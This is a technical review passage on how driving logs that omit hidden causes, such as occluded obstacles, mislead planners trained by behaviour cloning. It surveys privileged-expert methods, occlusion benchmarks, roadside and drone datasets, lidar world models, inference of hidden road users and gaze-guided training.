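In the earlier example, a hidden obstacle ($u=1$) lay ahead in 5% of the apparently clear moments in the log, but never in a complete scene. For a planner with the same sensors as the logging vehicle, driving on similar roads, hidden obstacles are about as common as in the log:

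$$p_{\mathrm{run}}(u=1\mid x)\approx p(u=1\mid x).$$

The clone therefore still brakes as often as human drivers would, at a rate of 5.45%. But it can't tell which of the apparently clear roads have obstacles, so it brakes on the wrong ones.

### The imitation gap

Grislain and colleagues define an imitation gap as a difference between the observation functions of the expert and the imitator, $O_{\text{expert}}\neq O_{\text{imitator}}$. Cloning fails when the expert's policy is the best one given what the expert observes but not given what the imitator observes.

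Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of a policy $\pi$, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy, and $\pi_L^{*}$ the best policy that uses only the learner's observations. The clone $\hat\pi$ averages the expert's actions over all the demonstrated situations that look alike to the learner. Its shortfall has two parts:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_L^{*})}_{\text{cost of seeing less}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_L^{*})-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{cost of copying}}.$$

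Better training can't recover the performance a policy loses because it sees less than the human driver, since even the best possible policy with that limited view would lose it too. Any further loss from copying the human's actions is avoidable in principle.

Some invented figures show how large each part can be. An obstacle lies beyond the brow of a hill in 5% of cases. Hitting it costs 100 points, braking hard costs 2, and slowing down a little before the brow costs 1 and always leaves room to stop. An expert who can see over the brow brakes only when the obstacle is there, for an average cost of 0.10. Without that view, the best policy is to slow down every time, which costs 1. The clone brakes hard in a random 5% of cases and otherwise drives on at full speed, at an average cost of

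$$0.05\times 2+0.95\times 0.05\times 100=4.85.$$

Of the clone's extra cost, 0.90 comes from seeing less than the expert and 3.85 from copying the expert's behavior. The clone doesn't slow down before the brow because it learned from an expert who had no need to.

Grislain and colleagues give the example of a car that must drive in fog after learning from recordings made in clear weather. Suppose the recorded driver travels at 90 km/h. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 70 m to stop. If the fog limits the view to 40 m, the highest safe speed is about 64 km/h. The recordings contain no example of a driver slowing to that speed on an open road.

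Expert answers during training helped with contexts that become clear over time, but they would not help here. An expert who can see through the fog would say that 90 km/h is fine whenever the road is clear. Grislain and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the learner has to behave differently from the expert. If it does, it needs information from outside the demonstrations, such as a reward or prior knowledge of good driving.

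The experiment uses a maze of 13 by 13 squares, similar to the corridor described earlier. The expert knows where the goal is, but the learner sees it only from close by. Cloning never reached the best score possible with the learner's view, because the demonstrations contain no exploring. When the expert and learner had the same view, cloning quickly reached the maximum, even if both saw only the nearby squares. Cloning therefore failed because the expert saw more than the learner, not because of the restricted view alone.

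### Cloning with a penalty for bad driving

*IGDrivSim* ran its driving experiments in Waymax, a simulator that runs scenes from the Waymo dataset. The policy controlled only the ego vehicle. The researchers trained the policies on 152,808 scenes, about 31% of the original set, in which the ego vehicle averaged at least 0.7 m/s and its path crossed another road user's. They tested the policies on Waymo's validation scenes.

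They compared plain behaviour cloning with a version that adds a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a policy acts and learns from rewards. At every step, the policy loses one point if it overlaps another vehicle and one if it is off the road. The combined loss is

$$L=L_{\text{cloning}}+0.05\,L_{\text{reward}}.$$

The policy can't learn where to go or how fast from the penalty, so it still has to learn most of its driving from the recordings. The table gives the percentage of time steps spent off the road or in a collision, averaged over three training runs.

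| What the policy receives | Off road: cloning | Off road: with penalty | Collision: cloning | Collision: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recorded scene | 2.54 | 2.13 | 5.06 | 4.80 |
| Scene within 6 m | 1.68 | 1.13 | 5.31 | 5.09 |
| Scene within 4 m | 2.15 | 0.77 | 5.45 | 5.28 |
| 120° cone reaching 4 m | 2.39 | 1.10 | 5.73 | 3.70 |
| Own position with random error (standard deviation 3 m) | 2.96 | 2.39 | 5.02 | 4.66 |
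| Other vehicles missing at random 70% of the time | 2.71 | 2.20 | 5.30 | 4.95 |

With a 4-metre view, the penalty cut the share of time spent off the road from 2.15% to 0.77%, and the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 7.18% to 4.28%. The policy also adapted to its own view instead of copying the driver. Grislain and colleagues saw it brake hard when something entered its small field of view, in places where the recorded drivers had slowed earlier and more gently.

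The penalty also helped when the policy received the full recorded scene, so a restricted view can't be the only reason for the gain. Grislain and colleagues reply that even this policy has an imitation gap, since human drivers hear traffic and see things the sensors don't record. That may be true, but the demonstrator in the ego tracks was mostly Waymo's software. Covariate shift may also explain the gain. The penalty applies to situations the policy reaches by its own driving, so it trains the policy to recover from its mistakes regardless of what it can see.

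The pattern across the rows is better evidence for the imitation gap. The penalty reduced time spent off the road by 16% with the full scene, but by 33% to 64% with the three narrow views. The collision figures fit this pattern less well, because collisions fell by a large amount only with the cone, and by just 3% with the 4-metre circle.

Narrowing the view did surprisingly little harm to plain cloning. The policy with a 4-metre view collided slightly more often than the one with the full scene, but it spent less time off the road. Nearby road lines may be enough for steering, and a smaller input may be easier to learn from. A 4-metre view is much shorter than a real car's sensors provide, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.3 seconds. The benchmark shows that a simple penalty can improve a cloned policy with poor vision, but it doesn't show how much ordinary differences between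 human and machine perception harm one.

### Simulated experts that see through walls

In a driving simulator, researchers can replace the human demonstrator with a program. *Learning by Cheating*, a method from 2019, does this in two stages. A teacher program, known as a privileged expert, drives with access to the exact state of the simulated world, and a student network then learns to reproduce its actions from sensor data. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the method's influence to combining exact supervision during training with a student that needs only sensors when it drives.

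PDM-Lite is a common rule-based privileged expert for CARLA. It plans a route, predicts where the surrounding road users will be, and brakes if one would cross its path. It receives the positions of all road users within range, including those behind buildings. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) asked whether having this information makes PDM-Lite a poor teacher.

An earlier version of *LEAD* illustrates the problem with a fire truck approaching out of view. PDM-Lite stops before the truck becomes visible, so the student's training data contains a stop with no visible truck, much like the grey car's log with no mattress. The researchers call the effect on the student causal confusion.

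To solve this, they changed the expert and recorded new demonstrations. The new expert doesn't receive information about road users that the student's sensors can't detect, and it responds only to traffic lights within the camera's view. It is also more cautious. It brakes for a visible hazard nearby even if it predicts no collision, drives more slowly in the dark and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming cars as twice their real length, width and height when it turns across their path.

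The *Supplementary Material for LEAD* adds that the expert slows down before junctions with a blocked view and in narrow streets lined with parked cars. The software estimates how blocked a view is from how far the camera can see and how much of the scene it captures. PDM-Lite did not need to slow down in such places, because its input showed whether anyone was coming. The new demonstrations therefore include the caution that a driver with the student's view needs, and fewer stops without a visible cause.

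Nguyen and colleagues trained the same student network on each expert's demonstrations, which covered the same routes and were about equal in number. They scored it on two benchmarks.

| Demonstrations from | Longest6 v2 (36 routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (220 routes of about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 83.56 ± 0.32 |
| The new expert | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |

Both gains are larger than the spread between the three training runs. The new expert's driving score was almost the same as PDM-Lite's, 73 on the long routes and about 97 on the short ones, so a higher-scoring teacher doesn't explain the student's improvement.

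The scoring formula partly explains why the gain is so much larger on the long routes. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor for each offence, for example 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes a route but hits four vehicles scores 13, and one that hits two scores 36. A car has fewer chances to make several mistakes on a short route.

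The earlier version gives more detail on the long routes, where collisions with vehicles fell by about half and red-light violations by about nine-tenths for the same distance driven. Average route completion also fell, from 70.7% to 62.7%, although it varied widely between training runs. The higher score therefore came from fewer offences.

The results don't show how much of the gain came from restricting what the expert could see and how much from making it more cautious. The earlier version attributed exactly the same gain to visibility alone. The later paper describes both kinds of change, and the supplement reports them as a single step. The two are also hard to separate in principle. The paper treats slower driving in bad weather as a response to uncertainty, while the supplement lists it under visibility.

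Slower driving gives a student more time to react, so it could help even if hidden road users had never confused the student. According to the supplement, the adjustments for poor visibility lower the target speed by at most 1.75 m/s. The supplement also lists other differences between the two experts, including a cut in the speed limit inside urban junctions from 17.77 to 7.0 (presumably in m/s) and larger gaps to cyclists, but it doesn't specify whether the demonstrations in this comparison already included those settings. To isolate the effect of visibility, researchers would need a third expert that drives just as cautiously but still reacts to hidden road users.

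Even with the new demonstrations, the student's score on the long routes was less than half its teacher's. Richer route information, more sensors, more data and other changes raised the student's score to 62. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to limits of behaviour cloning, such as accumulating errors.

Other researchers adapt the teacher automatically. *RAIL* (2026) trains teachers that have privileged information so that students with a restricted view can follow them, and tests the method in simulated tasks where copying an unconstrained teacher isn't enough. Nguyen and colleagues consider it impractical to train teacher and student together in large driving simulations, because this usually requires extensive interaction with the simulator and a teacher that can learn by gradient descent. The best driving experts are often sets of rules, which researchers have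 to adjust by hand.

### The same hazard with and without an obstruction

Another kind of experiment keeps the planner the same and changes what it can see. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle into recorded Waymo scenes so that it came out from behind an obstruction into the car's path. They ran each planner twice. In the masked runs, the planner's input left out any road user that was out of sight. In the unoccluded runs, the planner could see through the obstructions, though the car could still hit them.

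The researchers also checked whether a collision was avoidable in each test. A program drove a reference car up to the hazard and tried up to 1,316 manoeuvres. In 484 of the 644 tests, at least one manoeuvre was safe even if the car began it only when the hazard came into view. In another 145, the program found a safe manoeuvre only if the car reacted earlier. The table shows collision rates for these 145 tests, with the masked rate first and the unoccluded rate second.

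| Planner | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | 100% → 7.2% | 100% → 26.8% | 100% → 3.7% |
| IDM at 30% of its usual target speed | 11.6% → 3.1% | 21.2% → 14.4% | 11.1% → 2.3% |
| IDM that allows for hidden road users | 23.7% → 7.2% | 32.6% → 26.8% | 16.0% → 3.7% |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% → 53.5% | 87.9% → 61.8% | 69.4% → 44.7% |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% → 73.9% | 79.2% → 79.2% | 90.3% → 90.3% |

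The test's design almost guarantees the ordinary IDM's masked rate of 100%, because the reference car uses the same driving model and these are the cases in which that car had no safe response left once the hazard appeared.

PDM-Closed, a planner that simulates candidate paths and picks the best, collided 25 to 30 percentage points less often when given an unobstructed view. Some pedestrians and cyclists start moving only when the car approaches, so slowing down also changes when they appear. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated those tests with fixed starting times. For cyclists that required an early reaction, the unobstructed view still reduced PDM-Closed's collision rate by 18.8 points.

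LatentDriver is the only planner in the table that learned to drive from recordings, and its collision rate didn't change. Ma and colleagues think the extra information probably never reached it. Its network receives data only on road users within an 80 by 20 m box around the car, and many hazards may have been outside that box. The result therefore doesn't show whether a cloned planner would use a better view.

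The two cautious versions of the IDM show what a planner can do without seeing more. The slow version had the same masked view as the ordinary one, which hit every pedestrian, but it hit only 11.6% of them. In the same scenes without the pedestrian, it covered a median of 23.9 m in four seconds, compared with 40.9 m for the ordinary version. It avoided many of the collisions because it was somewhere else at the critical moment. Ma and colleagues credited it with a safe response in only 6.1% of these tests, because their measure excludes runs in which the car arrives late or the pedestrian never sets off.

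A planner can do better with an unoccluded view even when the masked view is enough to avoid the hazard. In 56 of a separate set of 515 tests, PDM-Closed hit the hazard with the masked view but avoided it with the unoccluded one. In 35 of those 56, the reference car could still have avoided the hazard after it came into view. The unoccluded view therefore made up for slow reactions as well as missing information.

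### Teaching a planner to respond to hidden hazards

Ma and colleagues also used the safe manoeuvres as demonstrations. The program that found them had access to every road user's future movements, so it is another privileged expert. In demonstrations with a masked view, the car reacted when the hazard appeared. It reacted earlier in those with an unoccluded view. They trained LatentDriver on recorded driving alone or on an equal mixture of recorded driving and demonstrations. In another version, the only demonstrations were the masked ones, which made up about a fifth of the training examples. The first three columns cover the 484 tests in which a late reaction could still prevent the collision.

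| Training data | Collisions with the hazard | Safe responses | Car late, or hazard never set off | Distance in 8 s without the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving only | 78.4% | 6.5% | 11.1% | 71.1 m |
| With all demonstrations | 23.7% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 58.4 m |
| With masked demonstrations only | 26.9% | 41.9% | 22.1% | 65.1 m |

The demonstrations cut collisions by more than two-thirds, but they also made the planner hesitant. In 148 ordinary encounters from the logs, it stopped about 29 times, compared with four times after training on recorded driving alone. The recorded cars behind it couldn't react, and some drove into it.

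Leaving out the unoccluded demonstrations made the planner less hesitant and raised the rate of safe responses, but also slightly increased collisions. Demonstrators that react to what the learner can't see would produce this pattern. In an unoccluded demonstration, the hazard is often still far to the side when the car starts to brake, so it may fall outside LatentDriver's 80 by 20 m box. The planner would then learn to brake for no visible reason. But these demonstrations also contain earlier reactions and harder cases, and Ma and colleagues say their comparison can't separate these effects.

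They measured the contribution of slower driving, which *LEAD* did not. They took the planner trained only on recorded driving and scaled down its movements until it covered the same distance as the one trained on all the demonstrations. Slowing the planner achieved 57% of the reduction in collisions, although it rarely made a safe response. Caution alone could account for a similar share of the improvement in *LEAD*, but the planners and tests differ too much to assume the same figure applies.

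### Why the remedy does not carry over to human drivers

Nguyen and colleagues could remove the fire truck from their expert's input, rerun the scene and record what the expert did without it. Nobody can do this with a recorded driver, because there is no recording of what the grey car's driver would have done without seeing the mattress. Deleting more objects from the log would only leave more actions unexplained.

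Developers could discard the moments when a driver reacted to something hidden from the car's sensors, but they would first have to identify those moments. They could also record new demonstrations from people who see only what the sensors capture, for example on a screen. These drivers would be as cautious as that view requires, but they would be driving under unusual conditions. Self-play from on-board views avoids the mismatch because it uses no demonstrator.

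The gain in *LEAD* is also a poor guide to how much human demonstrations suffer from the same problem. PDM-Lite responds to objects hidden behind buildings, which a human driver can't see. A person in the ego vehicle has nearly the same obstructed view as the car's sensors, so the differences are smaller and of another kind. For example, the person may notice a siren, a pedestrian's glance, or debris too far away for the lidar to register. Surrounding drivers are a harder case because they see the street from different positions.

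A car's sensors can also detect things the human missed, such as a cyclist in the driver's blind spot. If the driver made many lane changes without noticing such cyclists, a policy that clones those lane changes learns to give cyclists there too little weight, even though it can detect them. Better sensors wouldn't correct this, because the demonstrations don't show what a driver with those sensors would do. Training in simulation with a penalty for collisions could correct it, if the simulated scenes contain such cyclists.

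Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations. They trained another version of the student on a mixture of simulated and real data, and its score on NAVSIM v2, a benchmark of real driving scenes, rose from 28.3 to 31.4. But they used the simulated data only to teach the network to recognise objects and roads, because human drivers and the simulated expert drive differently. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether demonstrations matched to the learner's view help on real roads.

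## Can the missing context be recovered?

Developers can't go back and film the mattress that the grey car's driver saw, but they can record future traffic from a better position or keep sensor data that the usual processing discards. They can also try to work out what visible drivers were reacting to, or limit each simulated driver to what that driver could have seen.

### Recording from the roadside

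*DriveE2E* uses 100 hours of footage from 15 junctions in Beijing, where cameras on high mounts film the traffic from several sides at once. Software detects and tracks the road users in each view and merges the results. The equipment also records the traffic lights, whose states are mostly missing from Waymo's logs. The researchers selected 800 scenarios and rebuilt them in the CARLA simulator. In each, they chose one recorded vehicle as the ego vehicle, fitted it with simulated cameras and lidar, and moved it along its original path to produce training data.

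The rebuilt scenes therefore contain nearly everything that was there, including what a car's sensors would have captured. The researchers ran two versions of the deletion test described earlier, one removing only the hidden vehicles and the other removing all hidden road users. The table shows the driving scores.

| Planner | Complete scene | Hidden vehicles removed | All hidden road users removed |
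|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 62.29 | 64.17 | 65.89 |
| UniAD | 77.62 | 76.80 | 78.49 |
| AD-MLP | 29.01 | 29.87 | 29.57 |
| TCP | 48.47 | 47.53 | 46.66 |

VAD's gain of 3.6 points fits the researchers' conclusion that incomplete scenes are easier. The other changes are less than 2 points, and TCP's score fell. AD-MLP gives a rough idea of the noise, because it plans only from the car's own past motion and doesn't react to other road users. Removing more of them should rarely hurt its score, but the score dropped from 29.87 to 29.57 when pedestrians and cyclists were removed too. So differences of a few tenths are probably due to chance.

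All four planners were trained on the complete scenes, so the test measures how difficult a scene is for a trained planner, not the effect of training on incomplete logs. The surrounding cars also replay their recorded paths, so one may still brake for a vehicle the researchers deleted.

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes another way incomplete logs can make a test too easy. A planner under test rarely follows the recorded path exactly, so it may drive into an area that the logging vehicle couldn't see. Real road users may have been there, but the simulator has no record of them and treats the area as empty. The planner then crosses what the paper calls phantom empty space and gets credit for driving safely.

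They avoided this problem by using drone recordings, which they converted into 1,182 test scenarios for nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark. Planners trained by imitation on nuPlan's own data lost up to 76% of their score on the new scenarios. The drop doesn't show how much the phantom space had inflated the old scores, because the new scenarios are also set in different cities, with unfamiliar road layouts and far more pedestrians and cyclists.

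### What roadside and drone recordings lack

The drone recordings come from a dataset that Dhaouadi, Meier and colleagues (2025) present in *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data*. The dataset's median position error is 4.8 cm. The researchers note that buildings can still block a drone's view and that drones have trouble with details close to the ground. A mattress is low and isn't a road user, so even a drone above the hill might record the grey car's braking without its cause. A camera also can't record the sound of a siren.

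Coverage is the larger limitation. The table compares three such datasets with the Waymo dataset.

| Dataset | Recorded from | Amount | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Cars | 574 hours | 1,750 km of road in six cities |
| *DriveE2E* | Roadside cameras | 800 clips from 100 hours | 15 junctions |
| Jayawardana and colleagues | Roadside cameras | 40 hours | 6.5 km of one motorway, in one direction |
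| Dhaouadi and colleagues | Drones | 15 hours | Five locations |

Meng and Ai (2026), in *Infrastructure-Centric World Models*, describe this as a trade-off between depth in time and breadth in space. A fixed sensor records one place for weeks, including its rare near-misses, while a car passes through many places but records each only briefly. A policy trained on 15 junctions may learn driving behavior specific to those junctions. Drones are easier to move, but according to *Extraction and Assessment of Naturalistic Human Driving Trajectories* (2020), a battery usually lasts only 10 to 20 minutes and recording requires sunny weather without wind.

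Fixed cameras also add errors. *HetroD* (2026) lists low resolution, which makes small objects hard to detect, and poor calibration, which puts road users in the wrong place. Jayawardana and colleagues tried to make their simulator less sensitive to such errors with label smoothing, which gives the recorded movement about 90% of the target probability during training and spreads the rest evenly over all 512 movements in the vocabulary. The realism score rose from 0.7698 to 0.7922. Smoothing makes a model less certain about every recorded movement, which helps when positions jitter, but it doesn't show whether a driver braked for something unrecorded or for no reason.

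Cleaning the data can remove context that the cameras captured. When two tracks came within one vehicle length of each other, Jayawardana and colleagues deleted one of them, because the vehicles seemed to overlap, which is impossible. They also deleted very short tracks and vehicles that appeared to be entirely off the road. Some of the deleted vehicles were probably real, and the cleaned recording still contains nearby drivers' reactions to them.

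A small but nearly complete dataset could still be used to estimate how often drivers brake when the road ahead really is clear. Ordinary logs don't contain this rate, which was 1% in the worked example. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 10,000 independent clear moments, which a few busy junctions could provide. Developers could then check whether a log-trained simulator brakes too often on similar roads. The rate might not apply elsewhere, since drivers may brake more often at a junction in Beijing than on an American suburban street.

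### Keeping the raw sensor data

Some causes are missing from a log even though the car's sensors detected them. A pile of leaves reflects lidar pulses, but it gets no box if the labelling software has no category for it. The shape of a wall that blocks a driver's view is lost in the same way. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' simulator, AutoWorld, keeps this information by learning directly from the lidar data.

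It begins by dividing the space around the ego vehicle into a grid of cells 0.4 m wide, extending 40 m in each direction, and marking the occupied cells. A network called a world model then learns to predict how the grid will change over the next few seconds. It needs no labels, because its predictions can be checked against later lidar data. Most cells contain roads and buildings that never move, so training gives extra weight to cells whose contents change.

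A second network, a diffusion model, generates the motion of all road users together. It starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into plausible accelerations and turns. Its inputs are the usual tracks, map and signals, plus the world model's predicted grids.

The researchers tested whether the lidar data help when the ego vehicle's view is poor. They drew lines of sight from the ego vehicle to tracked road users in nuPlan scenes, counted how often something blocked them, and sorted the scenes into three equal groups by this count. The table shows collision rates for the group with the most blocked views.

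| Simulator | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model with tracks only | 58.01% |
| Diffusion model with tracks and lidar | 42.68% |
| AutoWorld | 14.63% |

Nexus, a published simulator that uses only tracks, had a rate of about 51%. The models without lidar also got worse by more than AutoWorld did as the share of blocked views grew.

The drop from 58.01% to 42.68% is the clearest evidence that lidar data help, since the two diffusion models differ mainly in their input. AutoWorld's much lower rate may also be due to its sampling method. When AutoWorld generates several futures for a scene, this method makes them more varied but gives less weight to those with collisions or cars off the road. If the researchers used this method in the occlusion test, it would have reduced collisions regardless of what the model had learned about hidden objects.

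Results on the Waymo dataset suggest that sampling matters a good deal. Without a world model, the diffusion model had a realism score of 0.7472. Adding the world model raised it to 0.7597, and adding the sampling method raised it to 0.7746. Sampling accounted for slightly more than half of the total gain, although this test measured realism, not collisions.

The researchers' measure of occlusion limits the result further. They could count a road user as hidden only if it had a track, and offline labelling had often continued that track while it was out of sight. A van that the sensors never detected has no track, so they couldn't count it. The test therefore shows how simulators perform on streets where the ego vehicle's view is often blocked, but not when a cause is missing from the log.

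The researchers also did not assign scenes to the three groups at random. Streets with many blocked views may have more parked cars and narrower gaps, and lidar data would help a policy handle those even if the log contained every driver's reasons. The experiment proposed earlier, which deletes hidden objects from otherwise identical scenes, would avoid this problem if it also deleted them from the lidar data.

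Lidar can't reveal the mattress itself, because the hill blocks the laser pulses as well. It can reveal that nobody has seen the road beyond the brow. Suppose that in half of the apparently clear moments the sensors had a full view of the road ahead, while in the other half they did not, and a hidden obstacle lay ahead in 10% of those. A policy that can tell the two situations apart would brake at these rates:

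$$\text{full view: } 0.01,\qquad \text{blocked view: } 0.90\times0.10+0.01\times0.90=0.099.$$

The average is still 5.45%, but the policy now behaves correctly wherever the sensors had a full view. It brakes 9.9% of the time where the view is blocked, even in a simulated scene with nothing behind the obstruction.

AutoWorld's grid is also centred on the ego vehicle and extends only 40 m from it. A driver 80 m down the road may be reacting to something just ahead of them, which is outside the grid. The grid therefore provides the most detail about the area near the ego vehicle, which the log already covers best.

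### Inferring hidden road users from visible drivers

When a driver brakes hard, other people have reason to suspect an obstacle. Some researchers call this idea "people as sensors", because software can treat a visible driver's behaviour as a measurement of a place the car's own sensors can't reach. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) describes a method based on this idea that runs fast enough for use in a car.

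Their software uses one second of a visible driver's motion to estimate which 1 m cells are occupied in a 20 by 30 m area ahead of that driver. Because the same behaviour can have several explanations, the network gives a probability to each of 100 learned patterns of occupied and free space. If the driver is braking, the most likely patterns have something ahead, but if the driver is holding a constant speed, an open lane and a lane full of flowing traffic can be about equally likely.

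The software then combines the estimates from all visible drivers, using them only for cells that the ego vehicle can't see. It does this with evidential theory, which treats "no information" differently from "evidence for both". If a driver's pattern gives a cell an occupancy probability $p$, the software assigns the weights

$$m(\text{occupied})=0.95\,p,\qquad m(\text{free})=0.95\,(1-p),\qquad m(\text{unknown})=0.05.$$

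In an invented example, two drivers each imply $p=0.8$ for the same cell. The combined probability that the cell is occupied is 78.5% after the first driver, slightly below 80% because of the weight on "unknown", and 92% after the second. The rule treats the drivers as independent sources, so if the second driver braked only because the first one did, the software counts the same evidence twice.

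Itkina and colleagues trained and tested the method on recordings of one junction without traffic lights. The junction was recorded from above, so the researchers knew where the hidden vehicles were. They compared their method with two simpler ones that cluster driving behaviour and average the occupancy within each cluster. The table shows the share of hidden cells each method classified correctly.

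| Method | Occupied cells | Free cells | All cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering with k-means | 83.4% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Clustering with a Gaussian mixture | 83.8% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| Itkina and colleagues | 66.0% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

The new method had the best overall accuracy, but mostly because free cells far outnumber occupied ones. It correctly identified only 66% of the occupied cells, compared with more than 83% for the simpler methods. For a planner, missing a hidden car is usually worse than slowing down for an empty space. According to the paper, the simpler methods lean towards "occupied" in the regions that mattered for this test. The new method did better on a measure of how closely the inferred map's overall layout resembled the real one.

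More recent methods use the map and consider several road users together. *Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) improves on Scene Informer, which covers hidden areas with a grid of points and estimates whether each is occupied. Scene Informer's training penalises missing a real object much more than reporting one twice, so it tends to predict many false cars around one hidden car. The new method reduces these duplicates by pairing each real object with exactly one prediction during training. However, according to *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026), methods that learn to predict hidden road users still have great difficulty determining exactly where those users will go.

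Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained their network on the Waymo dataset, which raises the same problem as the AutoWorld test. Their training data treat road users as hidden if they have a track but are out of the ego vehicle's sight at that moment. A cyclist the sensors never detected has no track, so the data label the cyclist's location as empty. The network then learns to ignore the behaviour of drivers who reacted to that cyclist. Training on recordings from above avoids this, but the model then has to transfer from a few junctions to the streets in the logs.

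### Could inference repair a log?

A planner can slow down in response to an estimated hazard. Repairing training data is harder, because the software has to decide which recorded actions had a hidden cause. In the worked example, a driver who brakes on an apparently clear road has seen an obstacle in 83% of cases. If the software added an obstacle to the log in every such case, it would also add one for drivers who braked because they were looking for an address. The repaired log would then contain no braking on clear roads, and a clone trained on it would brake there 0% of the time instead of 1%.

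Instead, the software could give each example a weight equal to the probability that the road was really clear. That is 17.4% for a driver who braked and 99.5% for one who drove on. Training on the weighted examples would recover the correct rate of 1%. But to calculate these weights, the software needs to know how common hidden obstacles are and how drivers respond to them. Let $q$ be the assumed share of apparently clear moments with a hidden obstacle. If drivers brake for 90% of obstacles, the implied braking rate on clear roads is

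$$r=\frac{0.0545-0.90\,q}{1-q}.$$

The result is 1% with the correct value of 5% for $q$, and 2.8% with 3%. Both fit the recorded braking rate equally well, so we can't tell from the log which is right.

Other evidence can narrow the possibilities. A later frame may show the obstacle, or several cars may swerve at the same spot. Yan and colleagues restored the states of traffic lights, partly because a light has only a few states and follows timing rules, which debris, pedestrians and parked vans don't. As Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out, a car may also slow down because there is congestion ahead or its driver has noticed a parking space.

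### Giving each simulated driver a separate view

Most simulators give every driver the same description of the scene, including road users that a human in that position couldn't see. *Nocturne* (2022) was an early attempt to change this. The simulator limits each driver's view to a 120-degree cone reaching 80 m, and other objects can block that view. It represents vehicles as flat rectangles, so a driver can never see over a low car. Real drivers also look further ahead than 80 m at high speed.

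Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, used a similar idea in a simulated driver that learns from recordings. At every step, the software draws a map around the driver, works out which areas lie behind other vehicles, and gives each surrounding vehicle $j$ a value $m^j$ of 1 if the driver can see it and 0 if not. The network uses attention, a calculation that decides how much each vehicle influences the next movement. The software adds the logarithm of $m^j$ to vehicle $j$'s attention score $s^j$:

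$$w^j=\frac{\exp(s^j+\log m^j)}{\sum_k \exp(s^k+\log m^k)}=\frac{m^j\exp(s^j)}{\sum_k m^k\exp(s^k)}.$$

A hidden vehicle therefore has a weight of exactly zero. When it comes into view, its value changes to 1 and it can affect the driver.

Hu and colleagues tested versions with and without this visibility mask on encounters in which something partly blocked the driver's view. They compared the distributions of five features of these encounters in the simulation and in the recordings. The table gives the difference between the two distributions for each feature, where 0 would be a perfect match.

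| Feature of the encounter | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision when the driver starts to adjust speed | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| Closing speed at that moment | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Duration of the adjustment | 0.646 | 0.317 |
| Time to collision at the end of the adjustment | 0.149 | 0.144 |
| Closing speed at the end of the adjustment | 0.202 | 0.127 |

The mask halved the error in how long drivers took to adjust their speed and reduced the error in the final closing speed by 37%. The other three errors changed little, and one of them increased. All the encounters come from a single junction, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain. The full system also matched the recordings better than SMART, but that comparison is weaker evidence about visibility, because SMART ran with placeholders instead of a real map and Hu and colleagues' driver had extra training with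 rewards for matching these same five features.

The method leaves out some aspects of human sight. It treats only vehicles as blocking the view, although the researchers mention buildings as a cause of blind spots. The mask also depends only on what is visible at the current moment. If a cyclist passes behind a van, a human driver remembers the cyclist, but the simulated driver's network gives the cyclist a weight of zero until the van is out of the way.

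A visibility mask corrects errors about what a driver knew. In the earlier example, drivers change lanes without noticing a cyclist in the blind spot. With a mask that covers blind spots, the policy learns that drivers sometimes change lanes when they can't see anyone, not that they cut in front of cyclists they can see. Nguyen and colleagues had the opposite mismatch, a simulated expert that could see more than the student, so they limited the expert to what the student could see.

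The grey car's case is different because its driver knew about the mattress, which the log doesn't record. Masking can only remove information from the context, so it can't add the mattress. The road looks clear with or without the mask, so the clone's average braking rate stays at 5.45%, as it did when developers removed other features.

Hu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using recordings that show the junction from above and include most of the vehicles that drivers were reacting to. The mask could therefore start from a nearly complete scene. If they had used a log from a single car, gaps in the log would have affected the mask. For example, if a parked van that blocked the driver's view is missing from the log, the software treats the cyclist behind it as visible to the driver.

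## Can different training prevent the error?

Capturing the mattress would have required recording the street from somewhere else, so many researchers keep their existing logs and change the training. Some alter what the policy imitates, some let it practise on its own rollouts, and some stop using demonstrations. A method can reduce the clone's braking rate on clear roads from 5.45% to 1% only by adding information that the log lacks. Weakening the policy's reliance on misleading features can improve its driving without adding that information.

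### Changing what the policy imitates

People usually look at what they are reacting to. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use this to teach a policy which parts of an image matter. They put an eye tracker under the monitor while people played Atari games or drove in the CARLA simulator. For each image, software draws a bright spot where the person was looking, and fainter, wider spots for where they looked just before and after. Training then minimises

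$$L=L_{\text{cloning}}+\lambda L_{\text{gaze}}.$$

The gaze term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the squared difference between this map of spots and a map of where the network's last image layer is most active. The policy needs no gaze data when it drives.

The recordings cover 1,160 minutes of 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of driving. The driving recordings contain 20 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, which the researchers picked as the most likely to cause causal confusion. The gaze term raised Atari scores by an average of 13.0% over plain cloning in the ordinary games, and by 27.1% when the screen also showed the player's previous action, as in the 2019 experiments. In CARLA the gain was about 8%, both on routes from the training data and on routes with new weather and lighting, though the researchers trained only one model per method there.

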